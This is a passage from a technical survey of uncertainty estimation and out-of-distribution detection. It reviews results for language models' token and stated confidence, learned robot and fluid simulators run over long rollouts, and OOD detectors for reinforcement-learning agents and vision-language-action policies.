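| Llama, 8 billion parameters, school | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.783 | 0.833 |

TokUR did well on the competition problems, but total and aleatoric uncertainty gave almost identical results, and epistemic uncertainty was not clearly better in any of the four rows. Splitting the uncertainty therefore adds little for this purpose. Part of TokUR's success also comes from the length effect described earlier, because it adds up the uncertainties of all the tokens.

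Another experiment sorted 5,500 questions by how often a different model failed to solve them. Uncertainty scores rose with difficulty, which is encouraging if they are to serve as a warning signal. But within the harder groups, the scores were generally worse at separating wrong answers from right ones.

The method also worked outside mathematics. On zebra puzzles, where the solver works out who owns what from a list of clues, total uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.71, while the competing methods all did slightly worse than guessing. On programming problems, it did about as well as the best competitor. These experiments also did not test OOD detection.

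### A distribution over a sentence's uncertainties

Most of these methods combine token scores with a simple sum or average. *Dual-Side Uncertainty Estimation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the Normal-Inverse-Gamma distribution from evidential regression. Its model takes a social-media post or a pair of products and generates a sentence about the person's intention.

The method, called DUE, first computes an uncertainty for each token. It mixes the features from the last five layers of the network in ten random ways, averages the ten resulting predictions and takes the entropy. A small network reads the sequence of token uncertainties and outputs a Normal-Inverse-Gamma distribution for their mean and variance. Bayes' rule then updates this distribution with the observed values:

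ν⁺ = ν + n and γ⁺ = (νγ + nū) / (ν + n),

where *n* is the number of tokens and ū is their average uncertainty. If the network starts with γ = 0.4 and ν = 5, and 20 tokens have an average of 0.6, the new estimate is 14/25, or 0.56. The final score is this estimate plus a margin that depends on how uncertain the estimate still is.

Here the evidence is the number of tokens in the answer, which is an actual count, unlike the evidence in ordinary evidential regression. A longer answer gives a more precise estimate of its average token uncertainty, but its length doesn't mean that more training data support it, so the score isn't epistemic in the usual sense.

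Gao and colleagues tested how well the sentence score detects wrong answers. Its AUROC was 0.631 for social-media posts and 0.548 for shopping, compared with 0.578 and 0.514 for the plain average of token entropies. Some of the gain comes from training on examples of good and bad answers. Removing the part of the loss that ranks answers by the size of their error lowered the AUROC from 0.676 to 0.638 in one experiment.

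Gao and colleagues also tested inputs in which the text didn't match the image or video. This is closer to OOD detection, but the method trains on mismatched pairs, so the mismatches aren't new to it. A separate evidential classifier detected them with an AUROC of 0.92 for posts and 0.89 for shopping. The sentence score did not help much with such inputs, and its AUROC for finding unreliable cases fell towards chance as the share of mismatched pairs rose from 25% to 75%.

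### Can a network learn how often it has seen something?

*Supervised Evidential Learning in Next-Token Prediction* (Wang, 2026) directly tests whether evidence can reflect experience, using very small language models that predict the next character of a novel, either *Moby-Dick* or *Emma*. At this scale, it is easy to count how often each eight-character string appears in the training text.

Wang first proves that ordinary losses give a network no direct reason to learn these counts. Let *n(x)* be the number of times that string *x* appears in training. The total loss is

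Σ n(x) × (average loss at x),

where the sum runs over all the different strings. If the network can choose its output for each string separately, *n(x)* only multiplies one term of the sum. It changes how much that term matters, but not which output makes it smallest. The best output depends only on how often each next character follows the string, as a proportion.

In Ma and colleagues' example, the questions that appear three times and 3,000 times therefore have the same best outputs. The result applies to cross-entropy and the usual evidential losses, because each is a sum of per-example losses that do not depend on how common the example is. It is more general in this respect than Shen and colleagues' theorem, which gives the exact best output for one family of evidential losses.

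The proof does not rule out that counts might influence the evidence indirectly, since a real network shares its weights across strings and gets more updates from common strings than from rare ones. In Wang's experiments, counts had almost no effect. After controlling for the confidence of the prediction, the rank correlation between evidence and counts was −0.006 for the standard evidential method on *Moby-Dick*.

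Wang then supplied the counts during training. The network outputs its prediction and its concentration *S* separately, and the loss includes an extra term,

[log S − log (S₀ + n(x))]²,

where S₀ is a small constant, 5.4 for *Moby-Dick*. A string that appears 20 times has a target of 25.4. Wang withheld the counts for 20% of the strings to see whether the network could estimate them. On those strings, the rank correlation rose to 0.173 for *Moby-Dick* and 0.211 for *Emma*, which is a modest but consistent improvement.

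The clearest success was in detecting new strings, defined as eight-character strings that never appear in the training chapters. In the later chapters of *Moby-Dick*, *S* detected them with an AUROC of 0.759, compared with 0.493 for entropy. The figures for *Emma* were 0.763 and 0.487. Entropy fails because a new string can be just as easy to continue as a familiar one. The part of the network that outputs *S* has only 65 parameters, and the method reduced accuracy on *Moby-Dick* only slightly, from 47.3% to 46.7%.

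This novelty is still limited, because the test chapters come from the same book and many of the new strings are ordinary English that happens not to occur earlier. The AUROC also depended on string length, falling from 0.935 with four characters, when only 1.7% of test strings were new, to 0.649 with 16 characters, when 97% were new.

Wang compared the network with a simpler method, an index that measures the distance from a new string to the most similar of 50,000 stored strings. The index had an AUROC of 0.673 on *Moby-Dick*. In an earlier version of the study, with different code and slightly different text, the network scored 0.772 and the index 0.769, so the network's advantage is uncertain. Looking the string up in the training text gives a perfect answer but requires keeping the text or its counts.

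The learned evidence is more accurate in rank than in magnitude. On the withheld strings, most of which are rare, predicting a constant gave a smaller error than the network did (0.300 versus 0.556 on a logarithmic scale). The network did better than the constant only on common strings or when Wang weighted rare and common strings equally.

### Familiar strings, wrong predictions

Knowing how often a string appeared did not help find mistakes. Wang removed test predictions in order of uncertainty, starting with the most uncertain, and averaged the error rate of those that remained. The average was 0.306 with entropy and 0.534 with the learned evidence. The network gets about 53% of the characters wrong, so removing predictions in random order would give almost the same result as using the evidence. When Wang used a validation set to find the best mixture of the two scores, the evidence received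 no weight.

Of the errors, 56% occurred on strings the network had seen in training. Even a common string can have many possible continuations, while the continuation of a new string can be obvious. Entropy is much more useful for deciding which predictions to check.

Wang also tried another target based on how well a simple statistical model of the text agrees with the network's prediction. Combining this evidence with entropy lowered the average error rate only from 0.297 to 0.295. Using the statistical model's probability directly gave 0.240, so the network had learned only part of the useful information.

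### Typical frequency instead of actual exposure

A network could rank strings by their counts without any record of what it has seen. Common letter patterns usually occur in common strings, so it could estimate a string's frequency from its spelling. To test this, Wang copied 150 passages of 100 characters each into the training text eight more times and retrained the network.

A string that had appeared once now appeared at least nine times, so its target rose by 0.82 on the logarithmic scale (a factor of about 2.3). The network's estimate rose by only 0.016 for strings whose counts it was given and 0.002 for strings whose counts Wang withheld. Adding 32 copies raised the target by a factor of six and the network's estimate by 6%.

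A test with random strings supports the same conclusion. The network learned the counts it was given but couldn't estimate those of other random strings, and its AUROC for detecting new ones was 0.487. Random strings have no common spelling patterns from which to guess a frequency. Wang concludes that the network, at least at this size, learns how frequent strings of a certain form usually are.

This weakens the case for using learned evidence as a count of training examples. Such a score could still detect text that looks unusual, which may be enough for many OOD inputs. The experiments used two novels and a tiny network, and a large language model might retain individual passages much better.

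### Confidence stated in words

Another way to estimate uncertainty is to prompt the model to state it as a percentage in the generated text. This percentage can show whether the model tracks risk along a chain of reasoning, but it is neither a Bayesian nor an evidential score.

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor In Situ* (Theron, 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters on mathematics problems, which they solved step by step. After each step, the model produced one confidence estimate for that step and another for everything so far being correct. Claude Opus 5.5 compared each solution with a reference to locate the first wrong step. Its results matched a human's on 28 of the 30 solutions checked.

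Theron analysed 2,017 solutions that contained an error. These are the average confidence levels at the first wrong step:

| Model | Confidence in this step | Confidence in all steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.6% | 97.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| Phi-4 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The two columns are nearly the same. If the steps were independent and each had a 95.3% chance of being right, all of them would be right 79% of the time after five steps and 62% after ten. Real steps aren't independent, so the correct figure could be higher, but the averages still suggest that the models' confidence in the whole derivation follows the current step without accounting for the risk of error in earlier ones.

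Stated confidence also hardly changed when the models made mistakes. Confidence in the whole derivation dropped by ten points or more at 8.7% of Llama's first errors and at fewer than 2% of the other models' errors. When Theron compared wrong and right steps at the same position in the solution, the AUROC was between 0.500 and 0.561. The four models are fairly small and lack the long internal reasoning of newer systems, so these figures may not apply to the strongest models.

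The models corrected more of their errors, by 4 to 23 percentage points, when Theron replaced the stated confidence at the first wrong step with 10% rather than with 95%. But the same change after a correct step lowered the share of problems solved by up to 23 points, because the models abandoned sound reasoning. An uncertainty score that triggers such a correction would therefore need a low false-alarm rate.

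## Models run forward on their own predictions

When a learned simulator runs on its own predictions for a hundred steps or more, no real measurement corrects it, and early errors affect every later step. A useful error bar must therefore grow with the errors. Whether it does depends largely on what the model passes from one step to the next.

### Adding up motions

Odometry is an older and simpler case. It estimates how far a vehicle has moved between one camera image or laser scan and the next, then adds up these motions to get a position. Each estimate uses new sensor data, so an error doesn't affect the next input, but it stays in the position. An error in direction also causes a position error that grows with distance. If a car's estimated heading is off by 1° at the start of a straight 100-metre drive, its estimated final position is off by 1.7 metres even if every later estimate is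 perfect.

To track this, Damirchi, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2021), in *A Consistency-Based Loss for Deep Odometry Through Uncertainty Propagation*, train a network to output six motion values per step, three for translation and three for rotation, with a variance for each. They combine the covariance matrices of two steps as

Σ_total ≈ Σ₁ + A Σ₂ Aᵀ,

plus smaller correction terms. The matrix *A* converts the second step's errors into the coordinates of the starting point. The formula has no term for correlation between the errors of the two steps, so it would give too small a result if the network always erred in the same direction.

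On KITTI, a collection of recordings from a moving car, an average of 1.5% of the true motions fell outside the network's predicted ranges, compared with 16.5% for fixed ranges based on earlier errors. Part of the difference is because the network's ranges were wider, for example 0.30 instead of 0.12 metres in the direction of travel. The test covers single motions, so it doesn't show whether the combined uncertainty is right after hundreds of motions.

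In *DELO*, Ali, Aouada and colleagues (2023) applied evidential regression to odometry with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Their network outputs a Normal-Inverse-Gamma distribution for each of the six motion values. They define confidence as 1 minus the epistemic variance, and accept the network's estimates when confidence is between 0.2 and 0.7. Outside that range, they consider the network under- or overconfident and recompute recent positions with pose-graph optimisation, which looks for the path that best fits all the estimated motions.

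On four KITTI drives that the network had not trained on, the average position error fell from 4.2% of the distance travelled to 1.2%. However, Ali and colleagues did not compare this with recomputing positions at regular intervals, so much of the gain may come from the optimisation rather than its timing. DELO uses each step's uncertainty only as a trigger and does not add it up into an error bar for the position.

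### A simulator for a four-legged robot

Singh tested the robot simulator from *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025). Five predictors each output a mean and a variance for the robot's next state. The simulator uses the average of the five means as its next input and their spread as the epistemic uncertainty. When a walking policy is trained inside the simulator, a larger spread lowers the reward, which discourages the policy from entering states where the simulator is unreliable.

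Singh compared the spread with the simulator's errors on ten recorded episodes of 20 seconds each, which gave 20 separate trajectories of 400 steps. The spread ranked errors better than a plain step counter at every horizon from 8 steps on, so the rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps doesn't come only from spread and error both rising with the number of steps. On 70 shorter trajectories, the spread also beat another signal that needs no extra computation, the size of the simulator's predicted movement.

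The spread is too small even at the first step, where the input is a real measurement and no error has accumulated. The average error there is 8.3 times the spread, and only 16% of true values fall within one standard deviation. The shortfall grows with the number of steps. To get the correct 68% coverage, one would have to multiply the spread by 6.6 for one step, 31 for 100 steps and 42 for 368 steps.

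### Why the spread is too small

Disagreement cannot reveal an error that all the predictors make, as the experiments with deep ensembles showed earlier. This problem is worse here because the five predictors are small output layers on one shared recurrent network. Each predictor shares 89% of its parameters with the others. They all receive the same summary of the robot's past, so they cannot disagree about anything the summary leaves out.

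Singh trained fully separate networks for comparison. On 20 trajectories not used in training, this brought the spread 1.8 times closer to the error and raised coverage by 6 percentage points. But the separate networks had 3.5 times as many parameters in total, and when the parameter counts were equal, the gain was not statistically significant.

A second cause is that every predictor continues from the ensemble's mean. In the earlier example, two models predict 1.1 and 0.9 cm of movement per step, so separate runs end at 110 and 90 cm after 100 steps. If both models instead restart from their average after every step, they both begin step 100 at 99 cm and predict 100.1 and 99.9 cm. Averaging removes their disagreement after each step, so their spread stays at 0.1 cm however long the rollout is.

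When Singh instead let each predictor continue from its own output, coverage over 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33% for the released simulator. Versions that Singh trained from scratch came closer to the correct 68%:

| Ensemble, each member run separately | Trajectories | Coverage at one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Released simulator | 20 | 33% |
| Retrained, five members with a shared network | 20 | 42% |
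| Retrained, three separate networks | 20 | 48% |
| Retrained, five members with a shared network | 4 | 46% |
| Retrained, five separate networks | 4 | 60% |

The last two rows come from only two episodes, so the 60% is a rough figure.

The third fault concerns the variance that each predictor outputs for noise in the data. According to Singh, the code draws a random sample from the predicted Gaussian and trains on its squared error. On average, this loss is

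(μ − y)² + σ²,

where μ is the predicted mean, σ the predicted standard deviation and *y* the true value. Whatever the error, the loss is lowest when σ is zero. Singh confirmed this on artificial data with known noise, where the predicted σ was 22 times too small. With a Gaussian likelihood as the loss, it was almost exactly right.

The released method discards this variance and uses only the spread between predictors, so the faulty loss did not directly cause the 4.6% coverage. But the loss does mean that adding the noise variance back in would not repair the error bar, because the predicted σ is 1,827 times smaller than the simulator's error at the first step.

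Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe (2026), in *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning*, use a loss that avoids the collapse. Their network has a Gaussian distribution over its last-layer weights, and they train it on predicted trajectories with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

average distance from samples to the true value − ½ × average distance between samples.

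The second term rewards spread. If the mean is off by 1, raising σ from 0 to 1 lowers the CRPS from 1 to 0.60. The same change raises the loss in the robot simulator's code from 1 to 2. A single large error also has less influence than it would under a Gaussian likelihood, because the CRPS grows in proportion to the error rather than its square.

Brunzema and colleagues draw one set of last-layer weights and keep it for the whole trajectory, which has the same effect as running each ensemble member separately. Across 18 dynamical systems and recordings from an unstable robot, training on several steps with the CRPS gave more accurate long rollouts and better-fitting distributions than training with the usual one-step likelihood.

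Training on rollouts also improves the predictions themselves. Over 368 steps in Singh's tests, networks trained by teacher forcing had 5.9 times the error of those trained on rollouts and did worse on all ten episodes.

### A different correction for each horizon

The spread is too small by a factor that grows from 6.6 to 42 across horizons, so a single multiplier can't correct it. Singh instead fitted a separate multiplier for each horizon on nine episodes and tested it on the tenth. Coverage at one standard deviation then came within ten percentage points of 68% at every horizon.

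Coverage at two standard deviations was still only 84% over 100 steps, instead of 95%. The errors have heavy tails, meaning very large errors are more common than under a Gaussian. A multiplier widens the Gaussian but can't change its shape, so an interval with the right width for typical errors still misses too many large ones.

No record shows which data the released simulator was trained on, so the ten episodes may have been included. Singh therefore repeated the test with retrained networks on episodes left out of their training data. Average coverage over 100 steps was 67%, almost exactly on target, but individual results varied widely. Only 72 of the 180 combinations of multiplier, test trajectory and horizon had acceptable coverage. Coverage was too high in some cases and too low in others, and these errors largely cancelled out in the average.

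The wrong scale may matter little for the simulator's original purpose. The reward penalty only has to reflect the error of a single step, and an engineer can raise its weight to make up for a constant shortfall. Singh trained no policy, so the practical effect is unknown. The evidence is also limited to one robot with one gait on flat ground. All the test data resemble ordinary walking, so the 0.90 shows only that the spread can rank errors on familiar motion. Singh did not test whether it would detect an icy floor or a damaged leg.

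### A flow simulator before and after a recurrent network

Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues (2026) tested OOD inputs in *Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Their model replaces the part of a fluid simulation that takes the most computation, the movement of individual molecules. An autoencoder compresses the velocities in a small volume of fluid into a short code and can decode it back into velocities. A recurrent network predicts the next code from earlier ones. The researchers measured OOD detection with the autoencoder alone and with both networks together.

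The training data show a Kármán vortex street, the regular pattern of swirls that forms behind a cylinder in a current. The mildest of the three OOD datasets comes from the same flow but farther from the cylinder, where the swirls fade. The second is Couette flow, a steady flow between two plates, and the third consists of random numbers. The table gives the AUROC:

| Method | Networks | Fading swirls | Couette flow | Random numbers |
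|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Autoencoder | 0.952 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Deep ensemble | Both | 0.541 | 0.574 | 0.720 |
| Evidential regression | Autoencoder | 0.615 | 0.718 | 0.783 |
| Evidential regression | Both | 0.988 | 0.964 | 0.999 |
| Gaussian process | Autoencoder | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gaussian process | Both | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Adding the recurrent network made the best-known method nearly useless on the first two datasets and made a weak one an excellent detector. Monte Carlo dropout and the Laplace approximation had done poorly with the autoencoder alone, so the researchers did not test them further. The researchers used a dropout rate of only 0.1%, which makes the repeated passes almost identical.

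Ebert and colleagues attribute the ensemble's drop in performance to how they trained it. They used six autoencoders but trained all the recurrent networks on the codes of just one. Autoencoders trained from different random starts can encode the same information in different ways. A recurrent network trained on one autoencoder's codes can't properly process another's, so its predictions may be poor even for familiar flows. The ensemble members then disagree on every input, which makes the extra disagreement caused by an OOD input hard to detect.

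A further experiment supports this explanation. On the random numbers, varying the autoencoders while keeping one recurrent network fixed produced much more disagreement than varying the recurrent networks. Ebert and colleagues recommend training each recurrent network with its own autoencoder, but they have not yet tested this. Their result is therefore evidence against mismatched ensembles, but it provides little evidence about ensembles in sequential tasks generally.

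For evidential regression, both networks output Normal-Inverse-Gamma distributions. The method passes the distributions along the chain and merges them into one epistemic uncertainty at the final output. The paper describes the merging only in general terms and leaves the details to its code. Ebert and colleagues suggest that detection improved because the merged score accounts for how the two networks depend on each other. It may instead have improved because the recurrent network's own evidence is a better signal, since that network has learned how swirls develop over time. A score from the recurrent network alone would help decide between these explanations, but the paper does not report one.

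The Gaussian process measures how far the predicted code lies from the training codes, so it doesn't depend on whether networks agree. Its near-perfect scores are probably too favourable, because Ebert and colleagues chose its settings partly by how well those settings separated the OOD datasets. Tuning on test data is one of the mistakes that the OpenOOD benchmark is designed to prevent.

Each dataset also comes from only five simulation runs. With one score per run, comparing two datasets could only give AUROC values that are multiples of 0.02, so figures such as 0.541 must use several scores per run. Scores from the same run are likely to be similar, and the paper gives no margins of error. The drop from 0.952 to 0.541 is too large to dismiss, but small differences in the table mean little. The comparison is also between one network and two, and it does not show how detection changes as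 a rollout gets longer.

### Infoprop: separating noise from model error

The robot simulator averages away disagreement at each step, and the flow ensemble adds disagreement unrelated to the input. Trajectory sampling, a common way to run an ensemble forward, has a third problem. At each step, it picks one member at random and samples the next state from that member's prediction. The simulated states then reflect both the real noise of the environment and the ensemble's disagreement, so they scatter too widely.

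Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, designed Infoprop to keep the two apart. Suppose two members predict that a robot will move 1.1 and 0.9 cm, each with a noise variance of 0.04. Infoprop takes these steps:

1. It merges the predictions into one estimate, here a mean *m* of 1.0 and a noise variance of 0.04.
2. It computes the epistemic variance, which is the spread of the two means, 0.01.
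3. It draws a sample *s* from a randomly chosen member, say 1.25.
4. It computes what share of the total variance is noise, K = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8.
5. It draws the next state from a Gaussian with mean m + K(s − m), here 1.2, and variance (1 − K) × 0.04, here 0.008.

Over many repetitions, the next state has a variance of 0.04, the same as the estimated noise, while trajectory sampling would give 0.05. Infoprop thus removes the effect of disagreement from the simulated states but records it in the last variance, which is zero if the members agree. The more they disagree, the less we can infer from the sample about what the real environment would have done.

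Infoprop converts the remaining variance into an entropy and treats it as the information lost at that step. It stops the rollout if the loss at one step is too high, which suggests an OOD state, or if the total loss since the start is too high. In the experiments, the per-step limit was the 99th percentile of the information losses on real data, and the total limit was 100 times the 1st percentile. If the 1st percentile were 0.01 bits, the total limit would be 1 bit, and a rollout that lost 0.02 bits per step would stop after about 50 steps.

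The one-step limit requires only a score that ranks steps well, because any change that preserves the order of the scores moves the percentile with them. The limit on the total also requires a consistent scale, because a step that loses twice as much information should use up twice as much of the allowance. Neither limit requires an error bar with the correct coverage.

Infoprop assumes that the model does not underestimate the noise and that its errors average out to zero. The first assumption matters because the remaining variance can never exceed the estimated noise variance. If the noise variance is 0.04, the remaining variance is 0.008 when the epistemic variance is 0.01, and at most 0.04 however strongly the members disagree. In a model whose noise variance has collapsed, like the robot simulator's, the score would be close to its upper limit almost everywhere and would barely differ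 between mild and severe disagreement. The second assumption fails when the members share an error.

On a simulated one-legged hopper, Infoprop allowed rollouts of up to 100 steps, compared with about 10 for two earlier methods, and the simulated states stayed closer to the true distribution. Policies trained on Infoprop rollouts matched or outperformed those from the earlier methods on several standard tasks. Training was unstable on a simulated humanoid, and Frauenknecht and colleagues attribute this mainly to how the policy learns from the data.

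### Stopping rollouts in practice

The position paper *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, June 2026) presents Infoprop as a general way to keep a policy from exploiting errors in a learned simulator. Its main example on real hardware is the Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle robot that balances while it drives. In *Learning to Race in Minutes*, Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe (2026) trained the robot to race around a fixed track. The robot collected data, a computing cluster updated the ensemble and trained the policy on Infoprop rollouts, and the robot then drove with the new policy.

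After 11 minutes of real driving, the learned policy was clearly faster than a conventional controller that plans with a model of the robot. This comparison shows that the complete system works on a difficult machine, but not how much the stopping rule contributed, because the two controllers are of different types.

Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested a simpler rule while training a simulator of the same design as the one Singh examined. They end a training rollout once the five predictors' disagreement exceeds a threshold, but never before the fourth step. They set the threshold to the typical disagreement at the second rollout step, measured after a short initial phase of training. As the simulator improves, disagreement falls and the rollouts get longer.

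| Training rollouts | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps | Change in computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 | – |
| Always 8 steps | 0.274 | 0.458 | −66% |
| Stopped by disagreement | 0.288 | 0.389 | −72% |

Always using eight steps saved almost as much computation and gave a lower error over 32 steps. Using disagreement helped only over 160 steps. With Monte Carlo dropout, the rule worked as intended only at a dropout rate of 80%; at lower rates, rollouts mostly stopped at the four-step minimum.

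### Rollouts that return to familiar states

All these stopping rules rely on disagreement rising when a rollout goes wrong. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found that it can fail to rise in simulators that learn from camera images, which compress each image into a code and predict future codes. They trained such a simulator on four simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged figure run, and measured the disagreement among five predictors over 50 steps.

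In rollouts that began in unfamiliar states, the predictors' disagreement started high but soon fell to the level seen in rollouts from familiar states, while the predicted body positions moved further from the true ones. The simulator seems to have drifted towards codes that were common in training, whether or not the real body could have reached the states they represent. The predictors agreed because the code was familiar, although it no longer described the real situation. The simulator also predicted higher rewards than the same actions earned in reality.

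Part of the fall in disagreement may be a selection effect. Berger and colleagues chose the states with the highest disagreement as their unfamiliar starting points, and extreme values tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. But selection can't explain why disagreement stayed low throughout the rollouts from familiar states while the error grew.

In Singh's simulator, disagreement was too small but still ranked errors well. Here it does not rank them reliably, and multiplying the score by a different number at each horizon would not fix this, because a badly wrong rollout can have the same disagreement as an accurate one. Infoprop's running total would preserve an early warning, but it would then grow only at its normal rate while the error kept growing. When Berger and colleagues corrected the simulator's code with a new image at each step, predictions from familiar states stayed accurate,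 and the initially large errors from unfamiliar states shrank.

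## Agents, robots and vehicles: raising an alarm in time

Unlike the learned simulators in the previous section, a deployed agent gets a real measurement at every step, so it can compute a new uncertainty score each time. It is difficult to decide when those scores justify an alarm, because an unfamiliar situation can begin at any of hundreds of steps and a late alarm may not help.

### What counts as unfamiliar for an agent

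A walking robot trained on dry ground can leave its training conditions in several ways. Its camera may show snow, an unfamiliar observation. A heavy load on its back may change the effect of a given motor command, even though its joint angles and speeds look ordinary. Or the robot may make a mistake, stumble, and end up in a posture that never occurred in training.

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, distinguish state-based from environment-based OOD. The snow and the odd posture are state-based, because the agent has reached a state it rarely or never met in training. The load is environment-based, because it changes how one state leads to the next. Prashant and colleagues also count states with highly random outcomes as state-based OOD, although most other researchers would call that aleatoric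 uncertainty.

A score computed from one state at a time can, in principle, detect the snow and the posture. It can detect the load only indirectly, if the extra weight leads the robot into unfamiliar states. Detecting the load directly requires comparing an action's effect with the effect it had in training.

### Uncertainty about the value of an action

The early tests used agents that choose actions with a value network, which estimates the total future reward for each possible action. The disagreement among several estimates of the same value serves as the epistemic uncertainty.

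Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a grid of 12 by 4 squares. The agent always started in the left half and had to reach a goal in the right half. For the OOD test, the researchers swapped the two sides. They compared dropout with bootstrap ensembles, which had ten output layers on one shared network, each layer trained on a different random part of the data.

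The ensembles were more uncertain in the swapped world than in the familiar one throughout 10,000 training episodes. With dropout, the agent became more certain in the swapped world than in the familiar one during training. One explanation is that the spread from ordinary dropout does not shrink as data accumulate. But a version that learns its own dropout rates, which should avoid this problem, did no better.

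The follow-up study, *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020), added an alarm threshold equal to the average uncertainty on the training data plus one standard deviation. It also added LunarLander, a game in which the agent lands a rocket on a pad. The researchers moved the pad further and further from its training positions. They scored the alarms with F1, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of OOD states caught, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

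On the grid, the ensembles' F1 ranged from 0.67 for the mildest change to 0.96 for a much larger one, while dropout's ranged from 0.02 to 0.74 with no clear pattern. On LunarLander, the best ensemble reached 0.90 and dropout never exceeded 0.48. The ensembles' 0.67 on the grid is partly due to the labels. The mildest change moved the start and goal areas by one column each, so about 64% of the episodes labelled OOD began from positions that could also occur in training.

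Many agents have no such value estimates to compare, and instead use a policy that gives each action a probability. In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) used the entropy of those probabilities as the score. They reasoned that training should concentrate the probability on a few actions in familiar states and leave it more spread out elsewhere. They trained agents on four levels of CoinRun, a jumping game, and took the OOD states from new levels.

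The results contradict this reasoning. After the first training update, the policy's entropy had an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.78. After full training, its AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.76 and was mostly lower than that of the comparison methods. The trained policy had probably become decisive in new levels too, either because it had learned skills that transfer or because it was overconfident.

*Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) compares dropout, ensembles and DropConnect, which switches off random weights instead of whole units. The tests alter physical properties such as gravity and length in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and Pendulum, where it swings a pole upright. In the video game Pong, the benchmark corrupts the images.

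They conclude that ensembles work best overall, but their main tables give the best of several trials. On CartPole, the best ensemble trial had an AUROC of 0.993 and the best DropConnect trial 0.992. The averages over five trials are lower, and the amount of change often differs between methods:

| Changed property | Dropout | DropConnect | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, gravity | 0.69 (5 times) | 0.82 (8 times) | 0.77 (10 times) |
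| CartPole, pole length | – | 0.88 (4 times) | 0.88 (4 times) |
| Pendulum, pole length | 0.61 (5 times) | 0.64 (5 times) | 0.60 (one tenth) |
| Pendulum, pole mass | 0.68 (5 times) | 0.60 (5 times) | 0.57 (one twentieth) |

In CartPole, the longer pole is the only change that allows a direct comparison with the ensemble. DropConnect and the ensemble tied on it, although the ensemble varied less between trials. On Pendulum, dropout did best overall. The ensemble's clearest advantage was on blurred Pong images, where its best AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.71 for DropConnect. With strong noise, the two were about equal.

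These scores use one state at a time, so they can detect altered gravity only through its consequences, such as a pole falling faster than it ever did in training. These may appear late, or not at all if the agent adjusts to the change.

### Watching transitions instead of states

Prashant and colleagues' detector uses five networks that learn to compress the next state into a short code and reconstruct it, given the current state. They reconstruct rare transitions worse than common ones, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the state or the physics is unfamiliar.

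For each of four simulated tasks, the researchers ran 1,000 normal episodes, 500 with altered physics and 500 with random disturbances to the agent's actions. To test for unfamiliar states, they compared rarely visited states with common ones. The table gives the AUROC of their detector and of the value uncertainty that Sedlmeier and colleagues had proposed:

| Task | Value uncertainty, unfamiliar states | Value uncertainty, altered physics | Transitions, unfamiliar states | Transitions, altered physics |
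|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Ant (a four-legged walker) | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Pendulum | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| CartPole | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The transition detector and value uncertainty were about equally good at detecting unfamiliar states, except on Ant. When the physics was altered, the transition detector did better on every task, and value uncertainty did worse than guessing on Ant.

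This advantage seems to come more from using transitions than from the particular networks. An earlier detector, which predicts the next state with an ensemble, had an AUROC of 0.85 for altered physics on Ant and 0.70 on Pendulum, almost the same as the new method. But on CartPole it scored only 0.65, less than the 0.75 of DropConnect, which uses single states.

The "guarantee" in the paper's title refers to the share of OOD transitions that the detector catches. The threshold comes from reconstruction errors on normal transitions, so the detector can guarantee this share only if OOD transitions produce errors at least as large as normal ones. As the paper states the threshold rule, a confidence level of 95% puts the threshold at the 5th percentile of normal errors, so a single network would also flag 95% of normal transitions. The detector raises an alarm only if the errors of all five networks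 exceed the threshold, but at least 75% of normal transitions would still cause false alarms.

Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that the false-alarm rate is high and want to reduce it. They also report that predicting two steps ahead makes detection more accurate but delays the alarm.

### Robots that follow written instructions

A vision-language-action policy takes camera images, a written instruction and the robot's own position readings, and outputs motor commands. It is trained on task demonstrations, which can't cover every wording of an instruction or arrangement of objects. Training a second policy and comparing the two gives a measure of uncertainty, but both must run whenever a score is needed.

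*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) showed that a single policy can be enough to estimate epistemic uncertainty. The method applies the Gaussian process variance described earlier to the internal features that the policy computes for an observation, with features from the training demonstrations as the known points. It needs no further training and does not change the robot's behaviour.

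They tested two versions on SmolVLA, a small policy, with ten simulated household tasks. One uses features of the combined inputs and the other uses features from the part of the network that generates actions. The comparison score is the disagreement between two separately trained policies. For altered starting situations, some of the AUROC values were:

| Change | Input features | Action features | Two policies |
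|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction translated into German | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Light at 40% | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
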